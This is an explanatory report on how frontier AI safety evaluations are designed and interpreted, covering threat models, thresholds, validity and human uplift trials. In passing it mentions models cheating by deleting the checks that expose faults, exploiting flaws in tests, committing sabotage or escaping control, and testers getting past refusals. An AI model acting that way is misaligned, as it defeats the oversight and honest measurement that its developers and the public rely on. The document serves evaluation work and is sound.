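# Designing and Interpreting Safety Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

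## What frontier safety evaluations are and what decisions rest on them

A frontier safety evaluation tests whether one of the most advanced AI models could help someone cause serious harm or might act against its instructions. Most of these models are large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to write prose and computer code and can now carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The harms of concern include an attack with a biological weapon, a break-in at a power company, and a model that escapes the control of the people running it.

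Developers run such tests on their own models before release, and governments run them too. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has a centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. By May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Outside firms and research groups also write tests. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test to help government agencies judge the risk from a model, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

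Evaluation results mainly inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Governments also use them to check companies' claims about their models and to prepare for future developments. The AI Security Institute described these uses in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, but judged the science too immature for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

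### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. For example, testers check whether the model can break into a simulated company computer network.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might ask it to repair a faulty program while leaving it able to delete the check that exposes the fault. Many models could cheat this way, so testers measure how many do and how often.

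A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and other protections stop harmful use. For example, skilled testers might spend a week trying to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and record whether it reveals any of that information.

A human uplift study measures how much better people perform with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives an example from biology in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. One group gets an AI model, another gets only web search, and both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results indicates how much the model adds to the danger.

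These tests measure different things, and much of the confusion in public discussion comes from mistaking one kind of result for another. If a developer announces that its chatbot refused 99% of dangerous requests, that is a safeguard result. It doesn't show what the model knows, or what it would do for a user who got past the refusals.

Two other terms common in evaluation reports, "benchmark" and "red-teaming", describe methods that can be used in more than one kind of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with standard, usually automatic, scoring, which lets testers compare models over time. In red-teaming, people, or sometimes other programs, act as attackers and look for whatever they can find. The AI Security Institute uses red-teaming to probe both a model's abilities and its safeguards.

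### The model and the system around it

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The public uses a system, which combines the model with the developer's standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search.

For tasks that take many steps, the important addition to a model is a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For example, a model with a scaffold can search a network for weak points by issuing commands, reading the output and trying something else when an attempt fails. Without the scaffold, it could only describe how to do the search.

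The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the model and the full system, which includes the safeguards. Users rarely reach a model without its safeguards, so testing the system gives a more accurate picture of the product. Testing the model alone also matters because safeguards can fail, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters. The Forum therefore recommends running the most thorough capability tests after the model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds safeguards. Safeguard tests come later, and testers should repeat them whenever the developer trains the model further, changes the safeguards or adds a tool.

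Testing what a model can do without its safeguards usually calls for a helpful-only model, a version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests or has had that training removed. When an ordinary model declines a question about toxins, the refusal doesn't show whether it knows the answer. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers for a helpful-only version alongside the one they plan to release, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off and train the model further. According to Edwards, developers often give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

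A model may perform far below its best even if it never refuses a request. Elicitation means getting a model to show its abilities through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. The effort required ranges from rewording a question to building a new scaffold.

"We tested the model" is therefore a vaguer statement than it sounds. Two companies can host the same model and deliver materially different capabilities because one of them compresses the weights or limits how much text the model can take in, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. Systems also change after release. A developer that adds web search to a chatbot in March has a different system from the one it tested in January.

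### From a feared harm to a decision

A hypothetical case shows how a test can affect a release decision. A developer worries that a lone criminal with little technical skill could use its new model to shut down the pumps of a small town's water company. The developer writes a threat model, which is a description of who could cause what harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. The criminal has to get into the office network, move from there to the computers that run the pumps, and send the command to stop. Security specialists tell the developer that most amateurs give up at the second step.

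So the developer builds its test around that step. It sets up 40 imitation networks and hides a short string of characters, called a "flag", on the pump computer in each. The model starts in the office network, with a scaffold that lets it type commands, and has to find the flag. The AI Security Institute uses this format extensively, partly because a computer can score the test by checking whether the model produced the right string. The model finds 6 of the 40 flags.

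Before the test, the developer had set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add protections or stop. It had decided that 20 flags would mean the model could get an amateur past the difficult step, and that if the model reached that score, it would offer help with hacking tasks only to vetted customers. The model captured only six, so the developer releases it with its ordinary protections.

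The score of 6 was only a small part of the basis for this decision, which also rests on the specialists being right about the difficult step, on the imitation networks resembling real ones, and on 20 being a sensible threshold. If any of those assumptions is wrong, the developer could measure the score perfectly and still make a bad decision. This is why the AI Security Institute insists on risk modelling, which maps the pathways from an ability to a harm. In the institute's view, evaluation results cannot become assessments of risk without it. The institute says it aims to attach a set of tests to each threshold and to define in advance which results count as crossing it. Doing this in advance matters because a developer that already has a score and is close to a launch date has a strong incentive to set the threshold just above that score.

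Safety testing usually involves more than one test. The institute has described a three-tier pilot in which a worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next. The first tier consists of automated tests that take a few days to run. The second is one to two weeks of closer work, with elicitation tailored to the model and some expert red-teaming. The third can take several weeks and may include an uplift study. This saves a lot of expensive labour, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, the later tests won't be triggered. The institute lists this problem as an open question.

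A score such as 6 out of 40 also means little to anyone who hasn't seen the 40 tasks. A popular alternative is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to the stated rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The horizon is much shorter at 80% than at 50%, and it applies only to the kind of task tested, which is often programming.

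### Why a failure proves less than a success

Suppose a second team tests the same water-company model, using a scaffold that keeps notes between attempts and allowing ten tries at each network. The model now captures 23 flags, compared with 6 in the first team's test. The first score reflected that team's set-up as much as the model, and the developer relied on that score to release a model that was over the threshold.

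A model that succeeds at a task has the ability to do it, but when a model fails, the score alone cannot show whether it lacks the ability or the test did not bring it out. The International Network observes that testers who use a prompt that suits a model badly learn little about what the model could do with a good one. The AI Security Institute conceded in its early lessons that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might reach. Elicitation has improved since then, which makes failure stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability. It is still not conclusive, since there may always be a better scaffold that nobody has written yet.

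Successes are also limited as evidence. Models sometimes score by finding an answer online or by exploiting a flaw in the test, and those successes don't count. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task in the test, but it doesn't establish whether a criminal could do the same to a real water company with staff watching the alarms.

Other kinds of evaluation are lopsided in much the same way. One successful attack proves that a safeguard has a hole, while a week without one may reflect unimaginative attackers. One act of sabotage shows that a model will sometimes commit sabotage, but if the model commits none, the test may just not have included a situation that would lead it to. Uplift studies fit the pattern less neatly because a difference between two groups of people can arise by chance, though a study that finds no difference may have had too few participants to detect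 one.

In each case, the reassuring result is harder to establish, and it is usually the one that a developer with a product to launch wants. A rule-out claim, meaning a claim based on evaluations that a model lacks a dangerous ability, therefore needs much more evidence than a low score.

### Where the recommended practices come from

A handful of documents of differing authority cover frontier safety evaluations, but there is no single settled standard. Most of the documents are voluntary, and NIST issued two of them as drafts in 2026.

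The Frontier Model Forum's brief is the first in a series that draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms. Its contributors know the practical difficulties first-hand, but they also work for the companies whose models are being tested. The AI Security Institute said it was sharing its early lessons to start a discussion, not as firm recommendations.

NIST released AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents it as an initial public draft, and the International Network was still citing that version in July. NIST followed it on 24 November with a draft on uplift, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which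 federal agencies were instructed by executive order to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The centre behind both drafts has changed its name to match, from CAISI to CAISSI.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI carries more legal weight, because developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects what the testers set out to measure and not a fault in the set-up. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. A result is reproducible if someone else can run the same test and get the same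 result.

The July 2026 guide is the Network's first, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network has ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan and the European Union, so the guide is the closest thing to an international consensus, but its scope is narrow. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and most of its advice is about running them carefully, for instance by using separate tasks for tuning prompts and for computing the final score. It does not cover safeguard tests, propensity tests, uplift studies or tests of models acting through scaffolds. The Forum's taxonomy has no category for propensity either, so the question of what a model tends to do has the least guidance of the four.

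The international guide also puts the interpretation of results outside its scope, so an evaluator who follows it will have a carefully produced score but will have to look elsewhere for help in deciding what it means. NIST's draft on benchmarks has a part on analysing and reporting results, but it covers only automated benchmarks.

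## From a feared harm to a test that measures it

What a safety test's score can mean depends mostly on choices its designers make before they run it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that designers first name the decision the test will inform, then write the threat model, identify the abilities that matter most to that threat, and set the level at which those abilities become dangerous. They should build tasks only after these steps. All four writers worked at Pattern Labs (now Irregular), a security firm that builds such tests for AI companies and governments. They base their advice on practice and list experimental validation as future work.

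### Choosing the ability to test

In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of a new AI system. The official worries that it would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, such as power and water plants.

Before anyone writes a task, the official has to say how the result will feed into the decision. In the example, experts will interpret the scores, and the decision covers only the next year and only plants in one state. Those limits shorten the list of things to test. If the state has no nuclear plants, for instance, the test doesn't need a nuclear scenario. Using experts rather than an automatic pass mark also affects how much the test must record, because experts can notice when a success came from a quirk in the set-up.

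Gekker and colleagues then define a threat model in which the attacker is a developer who already works at the plant. Roughly, he has to start from his own workstation, reach more important machines, and run destructive code on them without setting off the security software. The harm is that the plant loses its servers.

That choice of attacker determines where a model could help. The developer can already program and knows the plant, so a test of programming, or of scouting a target from outside, would reveal little about this threat. He lacks the skill of getting from one machine to another inside a network, called lateral movement. Gekker and colleagues therefore choose to measure lateral movement, together with the ability to keep running malicious code along the way. In general, they look for abilities that are a bottleneck for the attacker, are the hardest part of the work, or let an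 attack grow in scale.

This narrowing means that a good result covers only insiders, and an outside gang might need help with quite different steps. The test may also target the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a test of whether a model can come up with ideas for new biological threats. A model could fail it and still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models with complementary strengths to get past a bottleneck that neither could overcome alone. The Forum's alternative is to simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, which removes the need to guess the bottleneck but takes far more resources.

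The remaining choice is the threshold. Malicious code that basic security software would catch is unlikely to do much damage in a monitored plant, so Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at code that, 10% of the time, moves through the network and causes damage, for example by wiping a server. Testers can run the code against the security products that the state's certification rules require. Gekker and colleagues chose 10% as a working assumption without deriving it, and a real official would have to defend the number.

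### Tasks, grading and conclusions fixed in advance

The published example stops at the threshold. To turn it into a test, testers might build 50 imitation plant networks running standard security software. The model would start on an ordinary employee's workstation, with a scaffold that lets it issue commands, and would have to change a marker file on a particular server, as a harmless stand-in for wiping the server.

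Even for a task this simple, testers have to decide whether to give the model internet access. If the model has access, it may look up a known weakness, so the test can't show whether it could discover a new one. Without access, the test is less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. Gekker and colleagues raise this dilemma for tests of whether models can find software flaws, and the threat model helps to resolve it. A disgruntled developer doesn't care whether the method is new, so testers should let the model look things up, or give it a saved copy of the relevant pages if a live connection would be unsafe.

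Borrowed tasks also need checking against the threat model. Several groups have tested models on challenges from CSAW, a long-running hacking competition for human teams. Some of those challenges have little to do with security, and one mainly requires a standard search method to solve a maze. A model could raise its "cyber" score by solving such puzzles without becoming more useful to an attacker.

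Grading should also fit the threat. An all-or-nothing score suits a model that acts alone, but if the concern is a person working with a model, partial progress matters because the person may be able to supply the missing step. The testers of the imitation plants could therefore record both whether the marker file changed and how far the model got.

They also have to decide what "10% of the time" means. A model that always succeeds on five of the 50 networks and never on the others has the same average success rate as one that succeeds once in every ten attempts on every network. The first seriously endangers a few plants with a particular weakness, while the second threatens all of them if the attacker can fail nine times without getting caught.

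Finally, the testers write down what they will conclude from each kind of result:

| Result | What the testers will conclude |
|---|---|
| The model succeeds in at least 10% of runs without an alarm | It is over the threshold, unless the logs reveal a fault in the set-up |
| It succeeds less often but regularly gets most of the way | It is below the threshold when acting alone; test it with human developers before deciding |
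| It regularly reaches the server but sets off alarms | It is below the threshold for plants with this security software; the result doesn't cover plants without it |
| It rarely gets past the first machine | Check the prompts and tools before drawing any conclusion about its ability |

Writing all this down before the run is called pre-registration. The Forum says some developers sometimes do it. A plan may cover the research questions, procedure, scoring criteria, statistical analysis and format of the expected results. Pre-registration makes it harder for testers to search the data for the answer they hoped for, or to adjust the criteria once they have seen the scores. It also gives others time to criticise the method.

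The Forum also thinks that pre-registration may sometimes be undesirable, because the field is so new that testers often discover flaws in a design only while running it. That does happen, but testers can still pre-register if they are allowed to amend the plan. If the security software in ten of the imitation networks turns out to be faulty, the testers can log the problem with a date, drop those networks, and report the score with and without them. Readers can then judge whether the change was justified.

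### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to check tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Hacking skill can't be observed directly either, so testers infer it from answers and completed tasks. According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the wider the gap between what testers measured and what they claim, the stronger their justification has to be. A score on textbook algebra questions supports a claim about textbook algebra almost by itself, but a claim about mathematical reasoning needs much more justification.

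People often mistake a high score on a knowledge test for evidence of practical skill. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. A score of 85% on the biology questions would not show that a model can teach a novice to grow a virus, though a newspaper might report it that way. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model can get a question right by understanding it, by eliminating the wrong options or by guessing, and the score is the same in each case. The test also leaves out the things that go wrong at a laboratory bench, where there is no list of possible answers to choose from.

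A more practical test can also mislead in this way. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from a Washington think tank, compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. These results don't contradict each other, because writing a protocol is a different task from doing the laboratory work. The laboratory result doesn't prove that the models were useless, and newer models may help more. But anyone who had treated the written protocols as a measure of laboratory success would have expected a large effect.

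Knowledge tests can also understate an ability. Some WMDP questions on computer security require a model to work out what a piece of software would output. A model that does 90% of the reasoning correctly but makes a mistake at the end gets no credit for the question, whereas an attacker could run the software.

Quick, simple tests can still serve as the first tier of a staged assessment if they are easier than the real task, so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the real task too. For example, a model that does badly on basic virology questions is unlikely to be a good virology tutor, though the inference is weaker if the model can search the web.

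Weak evidence of validity is common in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445 and answered a standard set of questions about each benchmark.

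About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Many benchmarks also reused readily available material, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators will use numbers that are easy to calculate by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

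These percentages are somewhat uncertain. On a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, so it is better evidence about how academics build benchmarks than about tests for dangerous abilities. However, the Forum makes the same complaint about the benchmarks its members use, calling their validity "often under-assessed".

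Two of the eight recommendations from Bean and colleagues may be the most useful for safety tests: measure the parts of an ability separately, and check for unrelated skills that affect the score. In the plant example, testers could separately score how well the model finds other machines, gains access to them and avoids detection. If the model also has to submit its results in a rigid format, they should test it on the format alone. Otherwise they might conclude that a model is bad at hacking when it only struggles with the format.

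### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose the plant test is sound, and developers using the model succeed in 12% of attempts. Absolute risk is the risk that comes directly from the system, so the 12% is the relevant figure for it. Marginal risk is the risk the system adds beyond the tools and information people already have. If the same developers succeed in 11% of attempts using just web search and free hacking software, the model adds only one percentage point.

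For a decision about releasing one model, marginal risk is usually the right question, because withholding the model prevents harm only if the model would add to the risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the body that later became CAISI, deals with marginal risk and recommends a baseline that includes the alternatives attackers already have, including existing AI models. Absolute risk is the right question for anyone who has to deal with the total risk, whatever its source. The owner of the plant needs to know that one attack in eight would succeed, even if the latest model contributes little to that figure. A government deciding whether to pay for better defences also needs to know the absolute risk.

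If the baseline includes earlier models, small increases can add up to a large one without any release failing the test. Suppose developers with web search alone succeed 2% of the time, and an AI company will release any model that raises the success rate by no more than five percentage points over what is already available. It releases six models in a row, each adding four points. Every release passes, and the success rate ends up at 26%, which the company might never have accepted in a single step.

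Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that if the sixth model were blocked, attackers could still use the fifth and succeed 22% of the time. This is a good argument when anyone can download the earlier models' weights, because nobody can recall them. It is much weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can add protections or withdraw it. Treating such a model as permanently available lets developers use one questionable release to justify the next.

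Testers can limit the problem by reporting two comparisons, one against everything now available and one against a fixed baseline, such as web search and ordinary software without any language model. The second comparison requires another group of participants, which adds to the cost. An absolute threshold, such as the 10% in the plant example, also helps because it doesn't change when a new model comes out.

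The same creep can occur when a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model it judged safe, a method the Forum describes as common. When a model is far from a threshold, the Forum considers modest gains acceptable without deeper testing. It adds that many developers may also set in advance an increase in scores, or a period of time, that triggers a fuller assessment regardless. The score trigger works against creep only if developers measure the increase from the last model they tested thoroughly, because a series of small gains, each measured from the previous release, will never reach it.

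### Specifying a safeguard test

A result such as "testers failed to get past the protections" means little without a description of the protections and the testers. The description should first list which protections were switched on, including any filters and account suspensions. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics and separated refusals by the model from cases where filters around it silently dropped the exchange. The rate of silent drops reached 78.6%. If a test counted these drops as refusals, a company could not learn from the result how the model would behave on a service without the filters.

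The same experiment gives a reason not to judge a product's safety by a knowledge test. Jin and colleagues measured what each model knew, how well it resisted persistent persuasion, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers once they complied. The correlations are rough because there were only 12 models, but the three measures clearly can't substitute for one another.

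The description also has to cover the testers' skill, time, access and information. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing the testers with the attacker in the threat model and making up for any shortfall, for example by giving the testers more access to the model or breaking the task into easier pieces. The testers should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. They also need a definite goal, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. If the goal is a harmless substitute for the real one, it should be no harder to achieve, because failing at a harder task wouldn't show that the real goal is out of reach.

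For the plant example, a specification might give four programmers without security training one week each on ordinary paid accounts, with refusals, filters and account suspensions all active. The testers succeed if they obtain code that reaches a second machine in an imitation network. The testers' skills match the insider's, but he can also copy a trick for getting past the refusals if a specialist publishes one. A sensible company would therefore add a team of specialists with more time, and treat whatever they find as something the insider might have next month.

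### What domain experts contribute

Testers need specialists in the relevant field at nearly every step of this design. Specialists know where people got stuck in past attacks, which helps testers identify a bottleneck. They can also spot an unrealistic task, and testers can compare the model's scores with theirs. When there is no direct evidence about how much ability is too much, the Forum says developers may rely on expert judgement and add a safety margin.

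Experts can also check automatic grading. In the study by Jin and colleagues, three specialists scored a sample of the exchanges and agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.91 for resistance to persuasion and 0.85 for the usability of harmful answers (1 would be perfect agreement). This agreement does not prove that their scores were right. The language model that graded the full set put the cases in a broadly similar order, but its scores were higher than the specialists' by about 24 points out of 100 for resistance and 18 for usability. Jin and colleagues therefore use the automatic grades to rank models, not to measure the absolute level of danger.

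Specialists often disagree about the threat itself. One may think the difficulty of lateral movement stops most insiders, while another thinks the fear of getting caught does. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* argues for having these disputes while designing the test, so that when the results arrive, experts should mostly be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. Irregular accepts that a dispute over the design can also make a test less useful, but considers a dispute over the results much worse.

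The test plan should still record any disagreement about the threshold. If the threshold is set at 10% but two of five specialists would have chosen 3%, the plan should include their figure and their reasons. The official making the decision should know, for example, that a score of 6% is below the chosen threshold but above the one the minority wanted.

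## Measuring how much a model helps people

In the plant example, the official needs to know how often developers succeed with and without the model. Testing the model alone can't measure those rates, because people misread answers, ask the wrong questions and give up. A human uplift study measures both rates directly. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running such studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants.

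### How a study works

Testers first recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat model. For the plant, that means programmers with no security training. Real attackers don't volunteer, and their motives and patience may be quite different from the participants'. The participants' experience with AI matters too. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

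The testers then assign people to the groups at random. If participants could choose, AI enthusiasts would probably pick the group with the model, and the testers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model or from the people who chose it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, though in a small study most of the talented people can still end up in one group by chance.

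The control group can usually use the internet but not AI tools, including the AI summaries that search engines display. This comparison measures how much AI helps people who already have the web, but not whether a new model helps more than last year's models. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies allow the control group only basic search, while others provide human experts or other software, so an uplift figure means little without a description of the control group.

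The time participants get should also match the threat, since an insider might plan for months. But in longer studies, participants have more chances to swap tips, and the developer is more likely to change the model. One team noticed that a public model had begun refusing more requests while it was still designing its study. Testers can avoid this by getting the developer to keep one version fixed until the study ends.

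A study needs a definite criterion for success, and the people judging the work shouldn't know which group produced it. The participants will know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations of it may affect how they work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot, argues that a single yes-or-no outcome discards much of the information. It recommends measuring success at several points in the task and recording how people use the system.

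Testers should fix the number of participants, the main outcome and the statistical test before starting. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, covers uplift studies from design to documentation. "GPAI" means general-purpose AI, and the guidance is partly for developers with duties under the EU's AI Act. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines adapted from fields that have used randomised trials for longer, such as medicine and economics.

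### Two ways to state the effect

Suppose 2% of the control group and 6% of the model group succeed. The difference is four percentage points and the ratio is 3. On an easier task, the rates might be 50% and 60%, so the difference is ten points but the ratio is only 1.2. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 40 successes on the harder task and 100 on the easier one, even though the harder task has the higher ratio. Testers should therefore report both measures along with the two success rates.

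Some studies report an odds ratio, which readers easily mistake for a ratio of success rates. The figure of 4.7 from the protocol-writing study that CSIS cites is an odds ratio. If 20% of a control group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 54% succeeded with the model, a rate 2.7 times as high.

### The largest laboratory trial

The 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier is the most informative public study of whether a model helps novices with physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

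The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. After four hours of training in using language models, 77 of them could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while 76 could use only the internet. They worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

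Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The participants received goals without instructions, had to choose their own materials, and could try as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups' work so the assessors couldn't tell who had used a model.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial in advance but had to amend the plan. For example, they cut the required yield in the virus task to a fifth because they had given participants too little material to reach the original figure. They made this change after the trial ended but before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new figure to favour either side.

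Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet but no models (6.6%) completed the core sequence, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean equal rates, so the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome.

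Other measures favored the model group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together and estimated that access to the AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but they added the analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

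### Why the result settles little

Nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. If three more people in the model group had done so, the ratio would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.79. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

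So "no significant effect" here is compatible with the model doubling novices' chance of success or reducing it. The pooled estimate narrows the range somewhat and makes a very large average effect unlikely, but only for these models and for novices with this much practice.

The novices in the model group weren't very practised at using the models. Their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (fragments of text), and 40% of them never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Videos may teach laboratory technique better than chatbots do, or the novices may not have known how to get good help from a chatbot. Those who used the models more were no more successful at the cell task, which is some evidence that more use alone wouldn't have helped, but not much evidence about what skilled use would do.

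The models in the trial are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only for the last part. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well users do with a model today and how well they might do a few years after its launch, once they have learned to use it. A release decision depends on both, but the trial mainly addresses the first. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

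### Written tasks and developers' own trials

Studies using written and computer-based problems have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts had shorter time limits and no AI.

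The gap between this study's results and those of the laboratory trial probably comes from the difference between written and laboratory work. Better models don't explain it, because the models in both studies came from roughly the same period. Even on written tasks, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, which suggests that novices have room to improve as they learn to use models.

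Developers' own trials have mostly been small and limited to written tasks. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. The groups had 8 to 10 people, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, listed no such trial for six other developers, although OpenAI had earlier run one on GPT-4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the ratios from Anthropic's trial as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. With groups this small, a few unusually able participants could change either ratio substantially.

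Anthropic has continued these trials in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published report on the model, lists a creative biology uplift trial alongside automated tests. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined expert red-teaming with two uplift trials, one on writing a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, average scores in the protocol trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up, where the model works through steps with tools. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, against 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but a protocol with four critical errors may still fail in the laboratory, which these trials do not test.

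Some trials now also need experts as participants. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats its recent Claude Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological and chemical weapons. The company's assessment therefore focuses on whether the model can replace expert researchers or speed up their work, which a trial with undergraduates can't determine. Experts are harder to recruit and more expensive, so large trials are becoming harder to run just as the review calls on Anthropic to expand its human tests.

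### When participants don't follow the plan

People in the control group may use AI anyway, which is harder to prevent than in a trial of an experimental drug because anyone can open a chatbot at home. Their AI use makes the two groups more alike, so it usually hides part of the effect. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study laptops and network, and kept the groups in separate rooms. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control group, who had internet access, still admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Some testers let people admit to AI use at the end without losing their pay.

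Motivation is harder to get right. A participant on a flat hourly wage may stop trying when the work gets tedious, whereas a determined attacker would continue. A bonus for success encourages effort but gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing written tasks by the hour with no bonus for performance, which reduced the temptation to cheat but may have reduced effort too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that incentives can dramatically affect results.

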